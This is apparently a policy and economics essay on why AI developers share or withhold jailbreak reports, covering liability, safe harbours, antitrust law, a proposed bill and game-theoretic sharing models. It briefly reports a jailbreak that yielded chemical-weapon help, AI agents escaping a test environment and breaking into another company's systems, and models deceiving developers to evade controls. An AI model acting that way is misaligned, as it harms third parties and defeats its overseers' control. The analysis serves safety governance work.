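A jailbreak report is evidence that the developer who received it knew about the flaw. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if the company had a dated report and did nothing. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability could deter developers from documenting risks at all. This fear would also discourage a developer from adding its own findings to a shared pool, since every member would then have a copy of the evidence.

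Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025. His email included evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Fear of liability could explain this, but so could an understaffed safety team. Ignoring a report is also a poor defence in court, because the sender can show when they sent it.

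Legislators could reduce the developer's liability for the harm itself. The bill SB 3444 would limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI testified in favour of it in April 2026 but withdrew its support after a public backlash, and Anthropic lobbied against it from the start. Such a limit might make developers less afraid of written records, but it would also weaken their incentive to fix the problems those records describe.

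A narrower law could protect only the act of sharing. A developer would then face no additional claims for sharing attack data, but would remain liable if it left the flaw in its own model. The United States took roughly this approach to conventional cybersecurity in 2015.

### Outside testers and safe harbours

Outsiders who test a model for jailbreaks usually break the developer's rules, because usage policies forbid attempts to get harmful output. The developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Many technology companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith. But AI Frontiers points out that these promises may not cover jailbreaks. Developers often exclude jailbreaks from their standard programmes for reporting flaws, as Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do.

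Criminal law adds to the uncertainty. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Act. However, the policy doesn't stop companies from suing under the Act, and it was written with conventional software flaws in mind. A tester who gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question has an account and uses the service in the normal way, so it isn't obvious that the Act applies.

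Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI developers offer safe harbours for this kind of testing, promising not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for it. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, so such a promise needs conditions that a developer can check, such as prompt private reporting. Bug bounties already give some testers permission, though often in return for signing a non-disclosure agreement.

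A safe harbour from one developer protects a tester only against that developer. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models needs a safe harbour from each company, or a law that covers all four.

### Duties to report to the government

A developer may fear that a finding it shares will count as an incident it must report to a regulator. This seems unlikely for most jailbreaks under current state laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". All three laws give the term the same definition, which has four categories.

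Three of the categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce the behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak that testers find before anyone has misused it would normally fit none of the four categories. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the laws covered even a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

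Reporting duties may grow, as a draft federal bill would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Anthropic has gone beyond the state laws by promising to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks, so officials may hear about those that people report to the company.

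Arnold and Llerena are more worried about the period when reporting is mostly voluntary, because companies that volunteer information will face greater scrutiny than those that don't. Badly designed reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report whatever its risk assessments find, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard for those assessments, it can avoid reporting problems by assessing less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena's remedies include minimum requirements for these assessments, clear confidentiality rules, and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports.

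### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. US courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Two developers that exchange jailbreaks aren't agreeing on prices or output, so the antitrust risk is probably small. It grows if they agree to delay new models until both have fixed a shared weakness. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis of proposals to slow AI development, warns that enforcers or plaintiffs could describe such arrangements as agreements to restrict output.

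Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason developers don't cooperate more on security. Company lawyers can't be sure what the law allows, and by the time they have reviewed a particular exchange, the information may come too late to be useful. The federal antitrust agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

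The article's main example is distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. US developers want to stop Chinese companies from doing this to their models. Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

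Some evidence also suggests that companies and their supporters overstate the antitrust risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials are sceptical too. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with concerns.

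Such remarks won't fully reassure a cautious lawyer, because private plaintiffs and state governments can also sue. Still, they suggest that antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to exchanging attack data than to coordinating releases. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that doesn't want to share for other reasons can use antitrust law as an excuse.

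### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information or help one another to address certain risks from AI. Just Security lists six:

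- theft or weaponisation of AI, including distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, if it seriously threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI or turn it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these risks
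- weaknesses that allow unauthorised access, if they create one of these risks or if one of the four countries directs the access

The bill would probably cover a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, but probably not one that gets it to write fraudulent emails. A pool that includes every kind of harm would therefore be only partly protected. Members would have to separate the protected records from the rest or accept some of the uncertainty they already face.

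The bill also protects companies that agree to reduce these risks by delaying the development or release of a model. Latta included such delays in an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

Several safeguards limit the protection. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. It would need internal controls that limit its use of what it receives for other purposes, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. A court could also stop conduct that was reasonably likely to increase the risks, even if the companies meant well. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office. The one-pager lists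 Google among the bill's supporters. The Just Security article also supports the bill, and its writers' institute advised the sponsors on the text.

The U.S. House version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee. By mid-September, negotiators had added the legislation to the annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source in a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

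Critics fear that an antitrust exemption would protect companies that collude. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared the requests to "moat digging", an attempt by the leading companies to keep challengers out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share the concern.

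*The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter article, argues that the largest developers compete in the same areas where they cooperate on safety. A company that helps decide how safe a model must be before release can influence whether a competitor's model reaches the market.

This objection is much stronger against joint delays and joint standards than against exchanging attacks, because a list of working jailbreaks doesn't help companies raise prices. But a pool of them could still exclude newcomers. If only the largest developers can join, they can train their filters on one another's attacks while smaller companies have to find every attack themselves, which gives customers a good reason to prefer the large companies. Open membership rules would help with this more than the burden of proof does.

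The bill could also be split so that one law covers only technical information about attacks. That law would meet most of a pool's needs and give critics less to object to, but it would disappoint supporters who want developers to be able to delay releases together.

### The precedent of 2015

The bill follows a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission found that some companies hesitated to exchange information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies stated publicly that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. Some uncertainty remained, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, under which companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information for cybersecurity purposes. The act also protects them from lawsuits over sharing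 that follows its rules.

According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed much about what companies were allowed to do, but it made the law far clearer. But the Act covers conventional cybersecurity, not the current risks from AI models.

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and let it lapse at the end of September 2025. It revived the Act that November, at first only until the end of January 2026. A company deciding whether to join a pool for several years can't rely fully on legal protection that may lapse, and an AI law with an expiry date would have the same problem.

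The Act also led to a direct test of whether companies share more once the law protects them. The Department of Homeland Security runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which companies and government agencies exchange indicators of cyber-attacks, such as the internet addresses attackers use. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation also fell. Officials attributed much of the drop to one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns.

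The legal protection was the same throughout those years, so a change in the law can't explain the fall. The Act removed some reasons not to share, but it didn't pay contributors, penalise members who only took data, or make the data more useful. The service lost most of its material when one agency left, so it can't have had many large contributors.

The protection may still have increased sharing, since nobody knows how much companies would have shared without it. The figures also leave out private exchanges, which the Act protects too, and some companies may have preferred to share privately with partners they knew.

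## Why withholding is the default when each developer decides alone

A developer that contributes attack data to a shared pool bears the risks of disclosure alone, while most of the benefit goes to other companies, including any that contribute nothing. This can lead every developer to withhold its data, even if all of them would be better off if everybody shared.

### The one-round sharing game

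Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, describe this problem as a game among N firms that have agreed to share security information. Each firm either discloses everything it knows or holds something back. In the simplest version, a firm gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L if it discloses itself. L includes the hours spent on documenting an incident, damage to the firm's reputation and share price, and customers who move to a rival. If k other firms disclose, a firm's payoff is

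sharing: kG − L

withholding: kG

Withholding is better by L, whatever k is. This makes it a dominant strategy, meaning a player's best choice no matter what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium of this game is for every firm to withhold, which gives each of them nothing.

If all N firms shared, each would receive G from the N − 1 others and pay L once. All of them therefore prefer universal sharing to no sharing whenever (N − 1)G is greater than L, or

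G > L/(N − 1)

For illustration, if there are six developers, with G = 1 and L = 3, then L/(N − 1) is 0.6, so the condition holds.

| Other developers that share | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |

If all six developers share, each gets 2. If one withholds while the other five share, it gets 5 and the others get 1 each. The group's total falls from 12 to 10, but the withholder gains 3. The other five have the same reason to withhold, and if all of them act on it, everyone gets 0. A developer that then shared alone would get −3.

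With two firms, this is the prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if the developers are neither mistaken nor hostile to one another. All six could read the table, agree that universal sharing is better, and still withhold, because an unenforceable agreement doesn't change the payoffs.

Reducing the loss from disclosure, L, doesn't solve the problem either, unless it falls to zero. A law like the protection Congress gave cybersecurity sharing in 2015 might lower L from 3 to 1. If every developer shared, each would then get 4 instead of 2, but a lone withholder would still get 5. This may be part of why sharing through the government's service collapsed despite the legal protection.

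A larger pool makes universal sharing more attractive but doesn't make an individual contribution more attractive. With G = 1 and L = 3, two developers who exchanged attacks would each lose 2, and universal sharing benefits everyone only when there are at least five developers. A sixth member adds 1 to what each of the others receives but doesn't lower L, and may raise it, because attacks could also leak from the new member.

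The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum do exchange some jailbreaks, so the game predicts too little sharing if read literally. One reason they share is that they deal with one another repeatedly, which Naghizadeh and Liu show can support sharing. But a firm in this game counts as withholding even if it conceals only part of what it knows. A pool of mostly old, patched attacks would therefore fit the game quite well, and outsiders cannot rule out that the Forum's exchange is such a pool.

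### Unequal developers and overlapping attacks

The simple version treats all firms as identical, but the developers whose models are hardest to jailbreak have less to learn from a pool. Suppose the strongest of the six developers gains only 0.4 from each of the other five. It would gain 2 and lose 3 from universal sharing, so it would prefer no pool. It might also hold the attacks that the others most want. The claim that everyone gains from sharing would then be false, and the others would have to offer this developer something besides their attacks to get it to join.

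Naghizadeh and Liu also consider a version in which the information overlaps, so each additional discloser adds less than the one before. This fits jailbreaks better, because two attacks often exploit the same weakness. Suppose the first contribution is worth 1 to each developer that receives it, the second 0.5, the third 0.25, and so on, with L still at 3. The six developers' combined net gain is then highest, at 2, when only one or two contribute. If all six contribute, they lose about 6.4 in total, because each takes the disclosure loss of 3 while the later contributions add little new information.

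A pool may therefore be working well even if only a few members contribute. Its organisers need to know whether the other members hold attacks that nobody has contributed, and they can't learn this by counting contributions.

### Attacks as a replacement for a developer's own work

So far, we have assumed that each developer has the same number of attacks to share whatever the others do. In practice, a developer that receives attacks from others may spend less on looking for attacks itself. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models this effect with two firms. Each firm spends money to protect its data, and if it shares what it learns, part of that spending also protects the other firm.

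Gordon and colleagues found that when the firms have to share, both spend less. Their security can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how easily one firm's spending replaces the other's. Both firms still benefit, because any given level of security costs them less. If sharing is voluntary, however, each firm has an incentive to break the agreement and rely on the other's spending, and together they spend too little.

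Developers may withhold attacks even if disclosure does them no harm. Suppose two developers each want ten different attacks to train on, and they never find the same one. Each has to find ten if they work alone, but only five if both share. If developer A stops sharing while developer B continues, B has to find all ten itself, and A receives them without looking for any. Naghizadeh and Liu also mention this incentive, but they leave it out of their game by holding each firm's security spending fixed.

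Gordon and colleagues also left out commercial rivalry by assuming that neither firm gains or loses when the other suffers a breach. They noted that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has a further reason to withhold information. AI developers compete for many of the same customers, so their incentive to withhold is probably stronger than in the model.

### Sharing that attracts customers

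*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by assuming that customers care about security. In its model, two competing firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Sharing can make customers more confident, which increases demand for both firms' products.

Under these assumptions, sharing and investment are "strategic complements", meaning that when one firm does more, the other gains by doing more. A firm may therefore share voluntarily. Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries, where customers can easily switch between products, and that larger firms benefit more. Firms also share more when they join one after the other than when deciding at the same time, because the first to join commits to a level of sharing.

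Some of the firms' gain from sharing comes from weaker price competition. This slightly complicates the case for treating exchanging attack data as harmless under antitrust law, since sharing could raise prices even if the companies never discussed them. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that firms left to themselves would share less than is best for society.

Their model does include a cost of disclosure, which they call leakage. Their example is Next Generation Software Services, a company that reported software flaws to CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. In January 2003 the company stopped working with CERT, claiming that CERT had passed its findings to third parties, including potential competitors.

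The two results are compatible because they depend on whether the gain in customers is larger than the disclosure cost. Suppose that in the example with six developers, contributing also brings in new business. If that business is worth 2, contributing still has a net cost of 1, and every developer withholds. If it is worth 4, every developer contributes, whatever the others do. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that the disclosure cost is larger.

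The reward for sharing may also depend on how many others share. If customers come to expect sharing only once it is common, contributing might bring in 1 unit of business for every other developer that contributes. A developer would then lose by contributing if fewer than three others contributed, and gain if more than three did. Universal sharing and universal withholding would both be stable, and a developer would contribute if it were confident that enough others would. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because a credible promise from a few large companies can be enough to give the others that confidence.

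For most developers, Gordon and colleagues' assumption fits attack data better. A jailbreak one company has found saves another the work of finding it. It doesn't fully replace the second company's own work, since an attack may work differently on another model and each developer still has to test its own model.

Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption requires customers to notice the sharing and reward it. They can't do this if the pool is confidential, as a pool of working attacks usually has to be. At most, customers can see that a company has joined, so it can join for the publicity and then contribute very little. A customer who does see a report may take it as a sign that the model is unsafe.

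The customer effect is more plausible for companies that sell security. Gal-Or and Ghose's example is an exchange whose members included Symantec, a security company with large corporations among its customers. A firm whose business is testing other companies' models can advertise the attacks it finds without embarrassing itself. Academics can similarly gain citations by publishing attacks. A large developer that sells to banks or hospitals might also gain, if those customers ask about sharing before they buy.

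Some companies benefit from sharing because they depend on one another. *Shall we collaborate* (Garrido-Pelaz, González-Manzano and Pastrana, 2016) models organisations that rely on one another's services. An organisation that is fully protected against an attack can still suffer when the attack hits an unprotected supplier, so it has a selfish reason to warn that supplier. Amazon was in roughly this position when it told Anthropic about the Fable 5 jailbreak, because it sold access to Anthropic's models. This reason applies to a developer's partners and customers much more than to its direct competitors.

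### When one report is enough

Sometimes several parties know of the same attack, and only one needs to report it. Suppose six companies sell products built on one developer's model, and each has discovered the same jailbreak. The developer will fix it after a single report. The fix is worth b to each company, and reporting costs c, which is less than b. Each company would rather report the jailbreak than leave it unfixed, but would prefer that another company report it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

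If the companies can't coordinate, each may report with some probability. To find the stable probability, let q be the chance that any one company stays silent. A company that reports is sure of the fix and gets b − c. A company that stays silent gets b unless all N − 1 others are silent too, so it can expect b(1 − q^(N−1)). In a stable pattern where companies sometimes do one and sometimes the other, both choices must be equally good:

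b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

q^(N−1) = c/b

Nobody reports if all N companies stay silent, which has a probability of q^N, or

P(nobody reports) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The following table gives this probability for different costs and numbers of companies.

| Companies | c/b = 0.1 | c/b = 0.5 | c/b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

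Adding companies makes a report less likely because each relies more on the others. With six companies and a reporting cost of half the benefit, each company reports about 13% of the time.

In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, more finders make publication more likely, because each acts on its own estimate of whether publication would do good, loses nothing by publishing, and doesn't wait for the others. Companies in the volunteer's dilemma agree that a report would help and disagree only about who should make it. Both problems could affect the same jailbreak if the people who find publishing attractive post it online while the companies that could quietly report it wait for one another.

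The dilemma also has stable outcomes in which no company leaves its decision to chance. If five of the companies know that the sixth will report, they have no reason to report too, and the sixth has no reason to stop, because the jailbreak would then go unfixed. The five are free-riding, but this is harmless. If b is 4 and c is 2, the group's total is 22 with one report but only 12 with six identical reports. To reach the better outcome, the companies only need to know which of them is responsible for reporting.

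If the disclosure cost c is greater than b, the benefit to each company, no company will report, even when it knows that the others won't. With b = 1 and c = 3, a single report would give the six companies a total benefit of 6, but the company that made it would be 2 worse off. Choosing one company in advance to report doesn't help here, because that company would refuse.

Lowering the cost of reporting helps gradually in the volunteer's dilemma, unlike in the sharing game. With six companies, the chance that nobody reports falls from 77% to 6% as the cost drops from 0.8 to 0.1 of the benefit. Legal protection and simple reporting forms are therefore most useful for attacks that many parties already know about. If only one developer has found an attack, it has nobody else to wait for and compares its own benefit with its own cost.

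The random version shouldn't be taken too literally, since companies don't decide at random. It also assumes that each company knows roughly how many others have found the jailbreak, but finders often don't know. A company that believes it is the only finder will report whenever c is less than b.

### Phishing websites and the companies that removed them

University of Cambridge researchers Moore and Clayton measured what happens when companies competing to fight phishing don't share data. In phishing, criminals send emails that appear to come from a bank and lead people to a fake website that collects their passwords. Banks hired specialist "take-down" companies to get these sites removed, and each company kept a list of the fake sites it knew about. *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"* (Clayton and Moore, 2008) reports that the companies sold their lists but did not share them.

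For *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (2008), Moore and Clayton obtained lists from two of these companies, which they called A and B, and from several other sources, including PhishTank, an open website where volunteers report phishing. They automatically checked when each site disappeared, so they could compare sites that a bank's own take-down company knew about with sites that only somebody else knew about. The results below are for October to December 2007 and leave out one gang that hosted its sites differently.

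| Who knew about the site | Sites imitating A's clients | Average lifetime | Sites imitating B's clients | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bank's take-down company | 2,267 | 13.1 hours | 1,540 | 16.4 hours |
| That company first, then others | 395 | 38.8 hours | 443 | 26.3 hours |
| Others first, then that company | 2,225 | 51.1 hours | 80 | 31.4 hours |
| Only others | 2,219 | 112.2 hours | 115 | 42.9 hours |

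Company A didn't know about 31% of the sites imitating its clients, and those sites stayed online more than eight times as long as the ones that only A knew about. Company B missed only 5%.

To turn the delays into money, Moore and Clayton estimated from visitor records that a phishing site caught 8.5 victims a day. They used an outside estimate that each victim lost $572. For the sites that A missed completely, the calculation was

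(112.2 − 13.9) hours × 8.5/24 victims per hour × 2,219 sites × $572 ≈ $44 million

The 13.9 hours is an estimate of how long a site would have lasted if A had known about it from the start. A's late discoveries added $18 million, bringing the total to $62 million. That was more than half of the $117 million that phishing put at risk for A's clients in those three months.

The published version, *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008), covered six months. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, summarises its findings. Phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the take-down company never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them late. Not sharing put an additional $326 million a year at risk for the two companies' clients alone.

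This dollar figure is rough, and it is less well established than the difference in lifetimes. Moore and Clayton called their cost estimates the product of several "fuzzy" numbers, and money at risk isn't the same as money lost. The sites that A missed may also have been harder to remove than the others, in which case sharing would have shortened their lifetimes by less.

Almost all of the estimated benefit of sharing would have gone to A's clients. Clayton and Moore estimated the benefit over six months at $163 million for A's banks, or 59% of the money they had at risk, and $3.5 million for B's, or 11%. B seemed to have a better list, but its clients were also smaller banks, which criminals imitated less often. Either way, B would have given up part of its advantage over A for a small improvement in its own service. The developer with the strongest model is in a similar position and has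 the least reason to join a pool of jailbreaks.

The banks and their customers also suffered more from the delays than the companies that decided whether to share. Moore and Clayton argued that the banks could demand sharing because they were paying for the service. They pointed to anti-virus companies, which had exchanged samples of malicious code since the early 1990s while still competing. Business customers could put similar pressure on AI developers, but they would first need to know how much a developer shares.

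Eric Olson, a vice-president of the security company Cyveillance, disagreed in a comment on the blog post. He wrote that finding phishing sites required heavy investment, and that the best companies would leave the business if they had to give their findings to weaker competitors. Olson was defending his own industry, but his argument is close to Gordon and colleagues' result that firms invest too little when others can benefit from their spending. Anti-virus software counts against his argument, at least for an industry in which every established company contributes.

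Another reader suggested that the take-down companies were in an assurance game, in which each would share if the others did. In April 2009, Light Blue Touchpaper (2009) reported that the companies were still refusing to share, despite proposals that addressed their competitive concerns. The evidence doesn't settle which game they were in, because they would have refused in a prisoner's dilemma and also in an assurance game where none of them trusted the others to go first.

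### How far the comparison reaches

The address of a phishing site is much safer to share than a jailbreak. Sharing it doesn't help the criminals, who set up the site themselves, and doesn't reveal a weakness in the company that found it. Companies hired to take down phishing sites had little use for the addresses of sites imitating their competitors' clients, except to sell them. If they wouldn't share even these addresses, AI developers will probably be more reluctant to share working attacks on their own models.

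Other differences make sharing easier for AI developers. There are only a few leading developers, and they know one another. Information about a jailbreak can help all of them, whereas a phishing address mainly helps the company hired to remove that site. The leading developers also have a common interest in avoiding a disaster that would bring strict regulation, while a take-down company could blame a phishing loss on its competitor. The study is therefore good evidence that competitors can fail to share when sharing would clearly help, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI developers will fail to share.

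Even when contributors have little to lose, a few of them may supply most of the data, as happened with phishing reports at PhishTank. Moore and Clayton examined its records from February to September 2007. About 3,800 people and organisations submitted an average of 53 reports each, but the two largest contributors, both anti-phishing organisations, submitted 93,588 and 31,910, together more than 60% of the total. Volunteers also voted on whether each reported site was a phishing site, and 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes.

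Most of PhishTank's users contributed almost nothing, but this did little harm because one report of a site was enough. PhishTank's list was nearly as complete as a commercial one. In a comparison of ordinary phishing sites, PhishTank had 8,296 and a take-down company had 8,730, with 5,711 on both lists. PhishTank was slower, however, because its voting delayed confirmation of a site by an average of 46 hours, while the company's employees checked sites immediately.

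The number of reports was also a poor measure of what people had contributed. About 60% of all submissions concerned one group of criminals, who gave each victim a slightly different web address. These 120,662 reports covered only 3,260 distinct domains. A pool of jailbreaks could have the same problem, since a contributor can easily produce a thousand variants of one attack.

A pool that relies heavily on a few contributors is also vulnerable if one of them stops sharing. When one agency withdrew from the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service, the many remaining members did not make up for the loss. A pool of jailbreaks with six members would have even fewer to replace its largest contributor, which might well be the developer with the least to gain from staying.

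## Reciprocity among developers who exchange attacks repeatedly

In a single round of the sharing game, each developer does best by withholding its attacks, whatever the others do. Withholding is riskier when developers exchange attacks every month, because a developer that withholds in March may receive nothing in April. Repetition can therefore make sharing stable, but only if the developers care enough about later rounds and can tell when one of them withholds.

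### The weight of the next round

In economics, a player's discount factor, d, is the weight it gives the next round relative to this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If d is 0.8, a benefit of 1 in the next round is worth 0.8 now, and the same benefit two rounds away is worth 0.64. A developer may have a low d because it is impatient or because it doubts that the exchange will last. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the exchange will end before the next round, its d can't be above 0.7.

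As before, each of N developers gains G from every other developer that shares and loses L if it shares itself. Suppose all of them share until somebody withholds, and after that nobody ever shares again. A developer that keeps sharing gets (N − 1)G − L in every round. Because 1 + d + d² + … adds up to 1/(1 − d), all those rounds together are worth

[(N − 1)G − L] / (1 − d)

A developer that withholds gets (N − 1)G once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if

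[(N − 1)G − L] / (1 − d) ≥ (N − 1)G

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ L / [(N − 1)G]

The weight a developer places on the next round must be at least what it loses by sharing divided by what it receives from the others. With six developers, a loss from sharing of L = 3 and a gain of G = 1 from each other developer, the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6.

| d | Value of sharing in every round | Value of withholding |
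|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 |

Although legal protection that lowers L from 3 to 1 left withholding the best choice in the one-round game, in this game it lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.2. But patience can't make sharing worthwhile for a developer that loses by universal sharing. If the developer with the strongest model gains only 0.4 from each of the others, its threshold is 3/2, which d can't reach because it can't be above 1.

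The threat to stop sharing is believable in one respect, since nobody gains by sharing alone once the others have stopped. But it also hurts the developers that carry it out. After a breach, each of the six could gain 2 a round by forgiving the withholder and resuming sharing, and a developer that expects forgiveness has little to fear from withholding. A temporary pause is more believable but deters less. A developer gains 3 by withholding and loses 2 in each round without sharing, so a one-round pause is never enough. A two-round pause is enough if d is at least 0.82, and a four-round pause if d is at least 0.64.

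The developers could instead expel the withholder and keep sharing among the remaining five, but the threshold for d in a group of five is 3/4. If d is 0.7, sharing is stable among six developers but not among five, so the expulsion would end the exchange for everyone.

Slow detection also raises the threshold for d. If the others take k rounds to notice, the withholder receives their attacks for k rounds without sharing its own, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ L/[(N − 1)G]. If rounds are monthly and detection takes a year, d has to be at least 0.96 a month instead of 0.6.

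Reciprocity also requires that developers not know which round will be the last. If they know, nobody has a reason to share in that round, so withholding in the round before it carries no penalty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A developer that expects to leave the market, or to pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the others, is already in something like its last round.

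Even if d is high enough, sharing isn't guaranteed. An outcome where every developer withholds is also stable in the repeated game, because a developer that expects the others to share nothing has no reason to share.

### Imperfect monitoring

The analysis so far assumes that everyone can see who withheld information. Naghizadeh and Liu instead assume that a monitor, such as a government body or a research group, publishes a verdict on each firm after every round. The monitor detects concealment with probability α > 1/2 and wrongly accuses an honest firm with probability ε < 1/2.

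False accusations are very damaging if a single accusation ends all sharing. With six honest developers and ε = 0.05, the monitor has a 26% chance of accusing at least one of them in each round. The next table gives the lowest d at which sharing is stable under that rule, again with G = 1 and L = 3. These figures are a worked example and don't come from Naghizadeh and Liu.

| Chance of a false accusation (ε) | Monitor catches 90% of concealment | Monitor catches 60% |
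|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | none | none |

Missed cases of concealment matter much less than false accusations. When ε is 0.10, sharing isn't stable even if the monitor catches every case, because honest members expect the exchange to collapse soon and so have little to lose by concealing attacks.

Naghizadeh and Liu show that patient firms can avoid this by responding more mildly and aiming the response at the suspect. In their example with two firms, nothing changes if the monitor suspects both firms or neither. If it suspects only one, that firm gets less from the exchange in later rounds and the other gets more. Their formula for the size of this shift, when both firms count equally, simplifies to

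shift = L / (α − ε)

With L = 1, the shift is 1.25 for a monitor with α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and 5 for one with α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4. An honest firm sometimes loses this amount by mistake, but it gains the same amount equally often when the monitor wrongly flags the other firm. A firm that conceals information loses more often than it gains, and its average net loss is exactly the L it saved by concealing. A poor monitor requires a larger shift, and no firm can lose more than it still expects to gain from the exchange, so the firms must be more patient.

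To cover any number of firms, Naghizadeh and Liu rely on a 1994 theorem by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin. The theorem requires that concealment change the pattern of verdicts, and that the change differ depending on which firm conceals, so that the firms can direct their response at that firm. Separate verdicts on each firm meet both requirements whenever α and ε differ. If d is close enough to 1, the firms can then get nearly as much as they would from full sharing. Somebody designing an exchange would most want to know how close to 1 d has to be for a given α and ε, but Naghizadeh and Liu leave this open. They also assume that monitoring costs nothing.

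Their second result doesn't need the monitor. After every round, each firm announces its own suspicions about the others, and the firms base their response on these announcements. A firm might lie to benefit itself, so the rules ensure that its announcements affect only how the others are treated, never its own future payoff. This removes the reason to lie, though in the basic version the firm is merely indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The result needs at least three firms, because when either of two firms could be the culprit, a third has to judge between them.

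Several observers can also be more accurate than one. Suppose each of five developers notices a sixth one's concealment 70% of the time and wrongly suspects it 20% of the time. If they act only when at least three are suspicious, they catch 84% of concealment and wrongly accuse an honest member 6% of the time. But this requires them to judge independently. If all five rely on the same news story and it is misleading, they will all make the same mistake.

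Commercial rivalry is a more serious problem for AI developers. A developer may win customers from a competitor that loses access to shared attacks, so a false accusation can be profitable even if the exchange itself never rewards it. The rules could limit false accusations by requiring evidence for each accusation or by having someone who doesn't sell models judge them.

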